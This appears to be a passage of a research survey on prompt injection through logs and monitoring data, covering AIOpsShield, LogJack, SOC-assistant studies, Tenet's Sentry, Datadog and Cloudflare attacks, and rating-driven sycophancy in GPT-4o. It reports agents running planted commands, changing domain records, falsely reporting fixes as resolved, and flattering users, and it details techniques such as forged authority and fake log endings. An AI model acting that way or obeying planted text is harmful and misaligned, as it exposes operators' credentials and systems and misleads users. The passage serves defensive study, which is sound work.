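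The researchers also say that the search patterns may not handle every input, so they recommend that engineers check them by hand. Some applications may write messages with too little structure for any pattern to capture. They add that AIOpsShield does not stop false information that reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool that somebody has installed for it.

For these reasons, Pasquini also recommended in CyberWire that operators restrict what agents can do and require a person to approve risky actions. Restrictions do not depend on anyone recognising a false diagnosis. An agent that cannot add software sources cannot add the attacker's, however convincing the text is. Human approval is less dependable because agents add accurate details to their reports, which can make a false diagnosis more convincing.

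### When the errors are real

AIOpsShield removes false text, but the attacker also causes real errors. Suppose an online shop normally has 50 failed requests a minute, and an alert starts the agent when the count exceeds 100. If the attacker requests 200 nonexistent pages in one minute, the count rises to 250 and the agent starts. AIOpsShield replaces the 200 page addresses with labels, but it leaves the count at 250 because that number is correct.

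The attacker can no longer suggest a particular repair but can still decide when the agent starts work and which symptom it investigates, so the agent may respond to a problem that does not exist.

The comparison with ordinary prompt injections gives some evidence of this. In the 43 percent of runs where the agent ignored the injected text, it usually proposed a repair for the errors the attack had caused, so the errors apparently influenced the repairs even though the text did not. AIOpsShield was not running in this test, but it would not have changed the number of errors.

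Such a repair could be harmless or even useful, like a limit on how many requests one visitor can send. It could also do damage, since an agent might restart a service that was working, pay for extra capacity, or block a network address that the attacker shares with honest customers. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure this, because their test of AIOpsShield counted an attack as successful only if the agent proposed the specific repair in the attacker's text.

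AIOpsShield might make deliberate errors harder to recognise. In one run of the comparison test, the agent suspected an attack partly because the requests were for nonsensical addresses. If AIOpsShield replaced those addresses with labels, the agent would lose that clue. It could still notice that all the requests came from one network address, unless the attacker used many.

Real errors can also distract an agent from another fault. *SREGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that keep online services running, added disturbances unrelated to the fault the agent was supposed to find. Every combination of agent and model then diagnosed fewer faults correctly. In several cases, the agent found evidence of the true cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance. These disturbances were not attacks, but an attacker could create similar ones by causing errors.

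Under these conditions, the agents in *SREGym* were better at repairing faults than at diagnosing them, because they often checked their work and corrected a wrong first guess. Such checks are less reliable when an attacker controls the errors. If the attacker stops sending bad requests soon after the agent makes a change, the error count falls and the change appears to have worked.

Operators could reduce this problem by using measurements that outsiders cannot easily manipulate. For example, a shop could regularly send its own test requests to pages it knows exist. If those requests succeed while errors for unknown pages rise, the agent has little reason to change the server. An attacker could still make the test requests fail by overloading the site, but that takes far more traffic than the roughly 100 failed requests that set off the alert in AIOpsLab.

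## Instructions hidden in cloud and security logs

Pasquini and colleagues misled repair agents by planting false diagnoses in logs, but direct orders planted in the same logs failed. Two other experiments from 2026 used different planted texts. *LogJack*, by Harsh Shah, tested whether agents that debug cloud systems would run commands they found in logs. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, tested whether an assistant that can only read security logs would overlook an attack.

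### How LogJack tests debugging agents

Shah wrote 42 texts and placed them in realistic records on Amazon's cloud service, such as application logs, error reports and the output of software builds. Twenty-six contain a harmful command, such as one that would give an account more permissions or copy data to an outsider. Six would let the attacker run their own code on the machine, and ten are harmless controls with ordinary errors.

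An outsider could plant many of these texts just by causing an error. Planting others would take more effort, such as contributing to a software package that the company uses in its builds.

Some attack texts are obvious and include a statement that they override the agent's instructions. Others are disguised as a standard repair, with an invented procedure number. A third group splits the command across several lines or hides it in structured data.

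Shah tested eight models from seven companies in April 2026, with three different prompts:

- **Active:** the agent may investigate problems and fix them.
- **Passive:** the agent should investigate and report, but not carry out any fixes.
- **Encouraged:** the agent must use its tools and carry out any fix it identifies.

Each model handled each text five times with each prompt, which gave 160 attack runs for each pair of model and prompt. The test program intercepted every command, so none took effect. It ended a run at the first dangerous command, because anything the agent did later would depend on the program's reply.

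### Which models ran the planted commands

Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and how often the model tried any dangerous command at all. With the active prompt, the results were:

| Model | Ran the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Recognised an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% |
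| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% |

Six of the eight models ran the attacker's code at least once. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 runs, and the two Claude models never did.

Disguising the instructions made them more effective. GPT-4o resisted one of the obvious texts in all five runs but obeyed a disguised one in all five. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying "The resolution is documented in the logs." The disguised texts resemble the false diagnoses in Pasquini and colleagues' attack.

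The passive prompt stopped most of the attacks. Llama still ran the planted command in 30 percent of runs, but no other model did so in more than 2 percent. But an agent with this prompt no longer repairs anything. The prompt also can't enforce passive behavior, because the agent still had the tools to run commands.

The encouraged prompt had less consistent effects. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 22 of 30 runs with the active prompt and 28 with the encouraged prompt, while Llama's total fell from 29 to 19.

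The percentages are less precise than they would be with 160 different attack texts, because each model's 160 runs used only 32 texts, five times each. If a model always reacted to a text in the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the margin of error for GPT-4o's 52.5 percent would be about 17 percentage points instead of 8.

### Detection and resistance

A model that recognises an injection can still act unsafely. Claude Sonnet recognised one in 115 runs and never ran a planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 31 runs. Claude Opus recognised an injection in 128 runs and tried a dangerous command in 25, including 14 in which it ran the planted one. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are separate abilities.

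These totals do not prove that detection and dangerous commands occurred in the same runs. For Sonnet, 115 and 31 add up to 146, which is less than the 160 total runs, so the two groups could have had no runs in common. The same is true of Opus.

Devstral's results are better evidence that the two abilities are separate. It recognised an injection in 16 runs and ran the planted command in 25, so in at least 119 runs it neither recognised the injection nor ran the command.

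Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious but still ran it after removing the web address to which it would have sent data. The shortened command would have changed a setting on a production system. It was still unsafe because the attacker had chosen the rest of the command too.

This run did not count as obeying the planted command, because Gemini had changed the wording. The word-for-word figures therefore leave out some successful attacks. The figures for any dangerous command include these cases, but also commands unrelated to the attack.

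### Dangerous commands without an attack

Shah used the ten harmless records to measure how often models try dangerous commands without an attack. No model did so with the passive prompt. With the active prompt, Llama did so in 22 of 50 runs (44 percent), Opus in 9 (18 percent), Devstral in 2, GPT-4o and Gemini in 1 each, and the other three models in none.

Some of the harmless records were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs staff had already made. Even without an attacker, an agent that treats such a list as instructions might do harm by repeating a repair on a system that no longer needs it. For example, it might again widen permissions that engineers had widened briefly and then restored.

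Opus tried dangerous commands slightly less often in the attack runs (15.6 percent) than on the harmless records (18 percent), so there is no sign that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Sonnet's rate rose from 0 percent on the harmless records to 19.4 percent in the attack runs, which suggests that something in the attack records affected it.

The planted text may not have caused the dangerous commands. Many of the attack records described faults such as missing permissions, and an ordinary repair for those faults may also count as dangerous. Shah's program identified dangerous commands by looking for certain patterns, which Shah did not validate.

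### Why commercial filters missed the text

Shah also ran the records through filters meant to detect prompt injections. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged 1 of the 32 attack texts, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect text that an agent's tools return, so it never checked the logs.

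The filters did flag the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the difference to developers training filters on direct orders, and to time stamps, service names and error codes making a planted command look routine. The amount of surrounding text could also matter, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the log's content.

Shah reported the problem to Google and Microsoft. Google replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around its safety filters, however serious.

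Filters have even less to detect when the planted text makes a false statement instead of giving an order. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 90 office, software and marketplace tasks. In one task, where an agent had to settle a refund dispute, an attacker could plant either an order to pay too much or a false statement that the higher amount was the authorised refund.

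A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of planted orders and goals from 15.0 to 2.4 percent, but that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent. The tasks did not involve logs, but a log entry that misreports a server's state is the same kind of false statement.

An attacker can also get past filters that check one log entry at a time by splitting planted instructions among several entries, none of which has to look suspicious alone. The attack works because the model reads the entries together. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, where it succeeded 76.4 percent of the time.

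For these reasons, Shah recommends checking the agent's commands as well as the logs. A request for administrator permissions looks the same no matter how well the text that prompted it was disguised. Shah found that this kind of check caught some of the attacks.

### A security assistant with no tools

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for intrusions. SOCs receive far more alerts than people can read, so some use language models to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang studied an assistant that performs only these tasks and cannot run commands.

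Such an assistant can still do harm, because a wrong label or misleading summary may give an intruder more time. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) argues that security testers who get an assistant to downgrade a serious incident should count that as a successful break-in, even if they never gain access to a computer.

An attacker can easily deliver text to an assistant that reads security logs. These logs record attempted intrusions, so one web request can contain both the intrusion attempt and an instruction for the assistant to ignore it.

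Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless. They added a planted text to one field of each attack entry, choosing only fields an outsider could write to. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini then processed each entry separately. They tried four kinds of text:

- **Blunt override:** an order to ignore earlier instructions.
- **Forged authority:** a claim that a security administrator has approved the entry.
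- **Fake ending:** text that imitates the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict.
- **Fake encoding:** an instruction formatted to look like encoded data.

They combined these with three tasks and four levels of defence, which gave 48 conditions. Without any special defence, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Planted text | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
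| Blunt override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Fake ending | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Fake encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attacks used forged authority, the model labelled 82 of 120 (68 percent) as benign. An administrator can legitimately approve an unusual entry, so a claim of approval is more plausible than an order to ignore instructions. But the attacker had written the field containing the claim, and the model could not verify it.

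The zeros in the last row serve as a control. The model recognised the attacks in those entries even though they also contained planted text, so its failures in the other rows came from the content of the planted text and not from a general inability to recognise attacks.

Blunt overrides mostly failed, as they had against Pasquini and colleagues' repair agents. Pandey and Bhujang's simple simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt overrides would hide 92 percent of attacks from an undefended assistant, but the overrides never worked on the real model when it labelled entries.

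### Summaries that leave out the attack

A summary can hide an attack even if every statement in it is true. For example, a log entry might record a request for a product page with a database command hidden in the web address to steal customer data. The summary might include only the facts that a visitor requested a product page and the server responded normally. It would then leave out the attempted theft, and the attacker would have used the assistant to filter the data that reaches the analyst.

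Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack on a summary as successful if the model followed the planted text, left out the intrusion, played it down or reached a benign conclusion. By this measure, the fake ending succeeded in 96 percent of cases. None of these summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitoring program that checked only for such labels would have missed every successful attack.

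The one summary that Pandey and Bhujang quote does not quite fit that count. It calls the traffic routine and says it "has been classified as benign", although the log entry recorded an obvious attack on a database. They may have counted only formal labels, and not uses of the word "benign" in a sentence.

Summaries were probably more vulnerable than labels because they involve more choices. Besides judging whether an entry records an attack, which is all that labelling requires, the model must choose which details to include and how much weight to give each one. Planted text can influence all of these choices.

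### Four levels of defence

In the basic version, the assistant received the log fields as plain text with a short description of its role. The second version marked each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third also replaced suspicious phrases before the model read the entry. The fourth kept the markings but restricted the model's output to a few permitted answers instead of replacing phrases.

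An attacker would be unlikely to use blunt overrides or fake encoding, since they rarely worked. The last column therefore shows the average for the other two kinds of text, calculated from Pandey and Bhujang's results:

| Defence | Average success, all four texts | Forged authority and fake ending only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marked fields, suspicious phrases replaced | 13.2% | 22.5% |
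| Marked fields, restricted output | 11.8% | 23.5% |

Restricting the output gave the lowest overall average, but it was no better than replacing phrases against the two texts that worked. It did better only against blunt overrides, which were already the weaker attack.

Restricting the model's output did not remove the effect. The restriction applies after the model has read the planted text, so it limits the answers the model can give but not the text's influence on which one it chooses. When the model labelled entries, the permitted answers were "benign", "suspicious" and "malicious", and a planted claim that an administrator had approved the entry could still lead it to choose "benign".

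Restricting the model's output may even have made one attack more effective. With marked fields alone, forged authority led the model to label 15 percent of attacks as benign. When the output was also restricted, the figure rose to 33 percent. This 18-point difference is larger than the margin of error for each figure, which is 7 to 9 points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the limited choice of answers tipped more decisions towards "benign".

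Restricting the output did help with summaries, reducing the fake ending's success rate from 75 to 38 percent. When the fake ending still worked, the model picked a permitted summary that made the attack seem harmless.

AIOpsShield replaces untrusted fields with labels for repair agents. This would be less suitable for a security assistant, because the words an outsider typed may be the main evidence of an attack. Pandey and Bhujang instead recommend that the assistant cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict.

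### How realistic the tests were

The researchers wrote the attack texts by hand in both experiments, and Pandey and Bhujang also generated their log entries from templates. Real logging systems may shorten or reformat a planted text before a model reads it, which could weaken the attack or help disguise it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive this processing in a real company's logging system.

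The agents in LogJack could run any command, but a company might give its agents fewer permissions. Shah therefore treats the results as an upper limit for more restricted agents. Other researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on commercial services.

Pandey and Bhujang's assistant read one entry at a time, so it saw the planted text without any other log entries. Real assistants often summarise many entries together. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 attack runs on five small open models that summarised entries this way. A search program first selected the entries most relevant to the analyst's question, and a model then summarised them. The planted text was meant to make the model include the attacker's email address in the summary as the contact for reporting the incident.

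With 10 log entries and one planted text, the attack succeeded in 60.4 percent of runs. With 50 entries, it never succeeded, although the planted text reached the model every time, so the models had not followed it. With 100 entries, it also never succeeded, but the search program had not selected the entry with the planted text, so this test does not show whether the models would have followed it.

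A large log is not a reliable defence, because analysts often narrow their search to a few suspicious entries, and an attacker can make planted text resemble the events they look for.

Karanjai and colleagues tested three commercial models on a larger set of 12,847 log entries, about a fifth of which contained planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average. Combining an input filter, a stricter prompt and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4 percent.

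### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated either experiment with models released since. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to how well current models resist injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of AI agents, GPT-4o-mini followed planted instructions in 33.8 percent of runs, compared with an average of 19.6 percent. Age is not the only factor, because the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse, at 41.9 percent.

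*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on technical compliance documents and also found large differences between them. Attacks succeeded 55.8 percent of the time against GPT-4o but only 10.7 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. Blunt overrides never worked on Sonnet 5, and several other kinds of attack worked at most 5 percent of the time. Its average was higher than that, so at least one other kind must have worked considerably more often. Attempts to falsify the contents of a document always succeeded against GPT-4o.

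Among tests on recent models, the one in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is the closest to Pandey and Bhujang's. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems and asked models to decide which security alerts to close. Fixed instructions planted in the logs caused Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to dismiss one attack but did not cause Gemini 4 to dismiss any.

Canale then used another model to write the planted text. Its only feedback was whether the alert had been closed, and it could revise the text and try again. Flash-Lite had already dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. Of the other 27, it dismissed 22 percent on the attacking model's first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts.

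Gemini 4 was harder to mislead. It dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without any planted text. With planted text, it dismissed 4 of the other 24 (17 percent) on the attacker's first attempt, and three more attempts had no further effect. The numbers are small, but planted text roughly doubled the number of attacks the model dismissed.

The successful texts were cover stories rather than orders to the model. One, for example, claimed that an engineering team had authorised a suspicious tool for an urgent repair. Forged authority had also been the most effective way to get attacks labelled benign in Pandey and Bhujang's study.

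### Limits outside the model

Gemini 4 also made serious mistakes when nobody was trying to mislead it. In another of Canale's tests, it removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but left analysts with no alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected.

Canale therefore limited which alerts the model could close. Alerts with a high risk score went directly to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90 percent confidence. Canale also improved the detection stage. In three simulations, the full system detected 127 attacks, only 25 of which depended on the model's decision. Gemini 4 hid none of these, but in three further simulations it hid 4 of 23.

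The adaptive attacker also failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted in this system. Twice it persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but both times the attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. The system was protected because it had several sources of evidence, and the attacker could not influence all of them.

A forged approval is easier to stop if the system can look up the real one. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested three small, older models that chose actions for managing a network. Some of the tickets, alerts and logs they read contained planted orders or false claims that a manager had approved a change. The researchers compared several defences over 240 attack runs:

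| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Warnings or markings in the prompt | 18.3% to 25.6% |
| Review by a second model call | 10.0% |
| Block on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Check against separate approval records | 0% |

Blocking all configuration changes also stopped every legitimate one. Checking each proposed change against the device, change and time in the approval records let all the legitimate changes through. Planted text, however convincing, could not create an approval record, because those records were kept in a separate system.

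This check depends on keeping attackers out of the approval records, and it works only for actions that need approval. It would stop an agent from making an unauthorised change, but not an assistant from writing a summary that leaves out an attack.

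## Attacks through Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare

In June and August 2026, the Israeli startup Tenet Security showed that planted monitoring data could also mislead agents connected to widely used commercial services. It called the June attack "Agentjacking" and the August attacks "Ghostjacking". Tenet ran the tests itself and describes them as controlled. As SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* notes, Tenet sells organisations protection from rogue agents, so it benefits if customers think the danger is large.

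### Why these services record strangers' text

Sentry collects reports of software errors. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report, along with a key that identifies the site owner's account. Anyone who opens the page can find this key, but it only lets them add reports, not read them, so Sentry considers it safe to publish. Datadog, a broader monitoring service, has a similar key.

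The software company Nutrient explains in *Emerging threats* why Sentry cannot easily stop strangers from sending it reports. Signed reports would need a signing key in the browser, where a visitor could copy it. Sentry could accept only reports that appear to come from the website being monitored, but a script can imitate those. A company that accepted no reports from browsers would miss crashes that happen only on its customers' devices.

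Cloudflare carries traffic to its customers' websites and runs a firewall that blocks suspicious requests. The firewall logs parts of each blocked request word for word, because analysts need the exact text to tell attacks from legitimate requests blocked by mistake. The sender's text therefore ends up in the log even though the request never reaches the website.

Fake monitoring records were a modest risk while only people read them. A stranger could use them to confuse an engineer or bury a real error, but the engineer still decided whether to run a command. Many coding agents now read monitoring records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and can also run commands or change settings.

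### From a blocked request to a changed domain

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the Cloudflare attack. The attacker sends a request that the firewall will block. In the field where a browser normally identifies itself, the attacker puts text that looks like a security scanner's finding about the company's domain records. These records tell browsers and mail servers which machines handle the company's traffic.

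Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. Tenet's demonstration used Cursor, a coding agent, with one connection for reading Cloudflare's data and another for changing settings. Cursor mistook the planted text for a real finding, changed one domain record and added another. An attacker could then have received the company's web traffic and email.

The agent also reported the problem as resolved, which gave the analyst less reason to check. Security software that looks for unauthorised access would have found none, because the agent used only permissions its owner had granted.

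The Datadog attack used a fake urgent alert that recommended a diagnostic command. When an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check for errors, it ran the command, which gave the attacker's program access to passwords and cloud credentials on the engineer's machine.

### One agent repeats a false finding to another

In the June attack on Sentry, the fake error report contained a "Resolution" section in the same format as Sentry's own advice. According to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), agents that received the report through Sentry's MCP connection could not distinguish this section from Sentry's advice. They ran the recommended command with the developer's permissions.

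The August version added a second agent, Sentry's AI, Seer. When Cursor asked Sentry about an error, Seer read the fake report first and included the attacker's fix in its analysis as its own finding. Cursor then ran the attacker's code.

Seer's analysis looked like independent support for the repair, but it added no evidence because it was based on the same report. It also hid the fact, visible in the original report, that the repair came from a field that strangers can fill in.

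Seer could attach a source to each claim, and Cursor could treat a claim as no more reliable than the record it came from. This would be hard to do well, because error reports mix outside text with useful facts about the crash. Cursor could act on very few analyses if it treated every one that drew on outside text as unreliable.

### Exposed organisations and successful attacks

Tenet's largest figures count organisations or keys that an attacker might be able to use:

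| Reported number | What Tenet counted |
|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Published Sentry keys that accept reports |
| More than 2,700 keys | Datadog keys visible on the public internet |
| At least 48 organisations | Cloudflare setups that might be open to the attack |
| More than 100 organisations | Agents that acted on Tenet's fake Sentry reports |

Only the last row counts agents that followed the planted instructions. A published Sentry key poses no such risk if the company has no agent that reads the reports, or if its agent cannot run commands.

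Tenet confirmed only six Fortune 500 companies among the 48 organisations with a possibly vulnerable Cloudflare setup. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures show only that 42 percent of them use Cloudflare and 48 percent use Datadog. The figures don't show how many have connected either service to an agent with the necessary permissions.

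The June attack succeeded 85 percent of the time against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The press reports omit the number of attempts behind this figure. They also omit the number of organisations that received the fake reports, so no success rate can be calculated from the 100 that acted on them.

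The "controlled" tests in June apparently extended beyond a laboratory. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran a software package that Tenet had prepared for the test. One of the assistants belonged to a technology company worth about $250 billion. None of the press reports says whether these organisations had agreed to take part.

### A fake alert at Nutrient

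On 3 June, Nutrient received a fake Sentry error in its production monitoring channel. The error included an instruction to run a diagnostic package whose name differed by one letter from a name Sentry uses. It also had labels that looked like permissions for an AI agent.

An engineer found nothing about the error online and asked a coding agent to investigate. The agent refused to run the command and warned that the package was probably an imitation. Nutrient's security team examined the package and found that it would have sent all the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server.

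Nobody has confirmed who sent the alert. The package labelled its traffic as a security scan by Tenet, and the alert resembled Tenet's test reports. It also arrived on the day Tenet told Sentry about the problem, six days before Tenet published its findings. But Nutrient considers the label a disguise, as does OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), a malware listing for a similar package that sent data to the same server. If the label was false, someone else was using this kind of attack before Tenet described it publicly.

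### Why LogJack found no planted commands

Tenet says its Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In LogJack, the same model never ran the planted command in 160 attempts. The two tests differed in several ways:

| | Tenet's Cloudflare test | LogJack, active prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code, a commercial product | Sonnet 4.6 in a test program |
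| Task | Review blocked requests | Investigate cloud faults and fix them |
| Tools | Could read Cloudflare's data and change its settings | Could issue any command, but the program intercepted it |
| Planted text | A fake scanner finding | 32 texts, some of them obvious attacks |
| Success | The agent changed the domain records | The first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly |

Tenet and LogJack define success differently, which explains part of the gap. Tenet's attack succeeds if the agent changes a domain record by any method, while LogJack does not count a reworded command. Even so, Sonnet tried a dangerous command of any kind in only 19.4 percent of LogJack's attack runs, far below 90 percent.

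Differences in the planted texts probably explain more. LogJack averaged its results over texts of varying quality, while Tenet could choose one that worked. Tenet also had one AI session write attacks against another and revise them after each refusal, using the refusals to learn what wording the target would accept. The press reports do not say whether Tenet wrote the Cloudflare text this way.

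The requested action may matter too. Changing a domain record is ordinary work for an agent that manages Cloudflare, whereas many of LogJack's commands would have copied data to an outsider or run unfamiliar code. Claude Code also adds its own instructions and tools, which could make the model more or less cautious.

Tenet's Datadog demonstration is harder to reconcile with LogJack, because Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran a planted command in the demonstration. But a demonstration needs only one success, and SC Media gives no success rate for it. LogJack's result of zero shows only that the model resisted the 32 texts tested, and it might not resist others.

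Tenet's 90 percent figure is also imprecise. If it comes from ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Running Tenet's text in LogJack, and LogJack's texts in Claude Code, would show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the agent.

### Who should fix the problem

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to make a fundamental change. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, adds that Sentry left the underlying fix to the companies that make models and agents, on the grounds that an error tracker has to accept whatever text an application sends. Tenet says Cloudflare and Datadog also acknowledge that they cannot fix the problem on their side.

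This is a good argument against asking Sentry to reject false reports, but Sentry also decides how to present the reports to agents. It could mark which fields came from outside and keep that text from looking like Sentry's own advice. Sentry also makes Seer, so in the August attack it supplied both the data platform and one of the agents.

Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, argued in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that agent makers cannot solve the problem alone either. Anthropic does not know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate new software package from a malicious one. Sentry cannot see what an agent does with the data after receiving it.

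Agent makers can still do a lot without knowing the customer's business. They can require permission before their products run a command that first appeared in an error report. They can also train models to resist planted text better, and the large differences between models in LogJack suggest that such training matters.

Customers choose which tools to connect and what each agent may change. Sternberg advises them to start by listing their agents and finding out which ones read data from outside the company. But a customer may not realise that a firewall log contains text written by outsiders, especially since the attack through Cloudflare worked with its recommended security settings.

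Sternberg compares the situation to early cloud computing, when providers and customers took years to agree on who was responsible for what. For agents, a reasonable division would have platforms label outside text, agent makers set safe defaults, and customers limit permissions, since none of them can do all three.

### What the proposed remedies would stop

Sentry added a filter that blocks the specific text Tenet used in its test. An attacker can avoid such a filter by changing the wording.

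Tenet also told agents to distrust the data their tools return, but the agents still ran the planted command. According to Sternberg, an agent treats the repair as the conclusion of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data does not seem to apply. Warnings did help in NetInjectBench, where they greatly reduced unsafe actions but did not prevent them all.

In August, Tenet recommended blocking agents' outbound network access by default. This would have interrupted the Datadog and Sentry attacks, which needed to download a program or send stolen data out. It would not have stopped the Cloudflare attack if the agent could still contact Cloudflare, which its normal work requires. Network blocks can also have flaws. Tenet found a way to get data out of Claude Desktop, another Anthropic product, despite its network restrictions, and Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

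Tenet thinks the best remedy is software that monitors what an agent is about to do and blocks harmful actions. Tenet sells similar software, but it has also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that restricts Cursor and Claude Code. After the LogJack tests, Shah also recommended checking agents' commands. The press reports don't include figures for how many attacks agent-jackstop stops or how much legitimate work it interrupts.

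Agent-jackstop also requires a person to approve every command. Approval would work well against the Cloudflare attack if the person compared the proposed domain record with a list of the company's own servers. It would work less well if the person saw only the agent's explanation, which would repeat the attacker's false finding. In the Nutrient case, a busy engineer could easily have missed the extra letter in the package name.

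Human approval becomes less effective when an agent asks for it too often. If an agent requests approval 100 times a day and an attack occurs once in 250 working days, only one request in 25,000 is harmful, and people will probably start approving requests without checking them. Companies could require approval only for important changes, such as new software, permissions and domain records, and let the agent read data freely.

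A company could also prevent the agent that reads outside text from changing anything. This would have stopped the Cloudflare attack, but someone else would have had to make the repairs. Separating reading from making changes is not enough if a second agent acts on the first one's conclusions, as in the Sentry case. There, Cursor would also have needed tighter limits whenever it worked from Seer's analysis, because part of that analysis came from a stranger.

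## User ratings that retrain a chatbot

Companies use ratings of a chatbot's answers to train the model, so an error in the ratings can change what the chatbot tells people who had nothing to do with the original conversations. The change can last until the company retrains or replaces the model. This can make the effect longer-lasting than that of a planted error message, which can mislead a repair agent but does not change its model, so the agent starts the next investigation as before.

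User ratings distorted a chatbot's behavior by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The same year, researchers showed that about 200 deliberate votes could change a small model's answers.

### How a rating becomes a reward

In the decision loop, the observation is a thumbs-up, the state it is meant to measure is the quality of the answer, and the action is a change to the model. Companies also collect signals such as heart reactions and whether the user continues the conversation.

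Most answers receive no rating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that users gave a heart to only about 0.1 percent of messages from Meta's chatbot. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely an answer is to receive a heart. They trained it on a million answers, each labelled by whether a user had given it a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of answers with hearts in this data to 10 percent.

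The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. The reward model can score any answer, so a few people's ratings affect the answers everyone gets.

A rating is an imperfect measure of quality even if every user is honest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a model trained on the ratings learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying question that had made it possible, so the model learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Collecting more ratings does not remove these errors, because they are systematic and do not average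 out.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

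The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Besides flattering people, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI says the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Neither account reports a test that removed only the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much of the change the ratings caused.

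The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### When flattery scores higher

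A simple calculation shows how an extra signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.9 and 0.7. The company keeps the main reward at full weight and adds the ratings with weight *w*:

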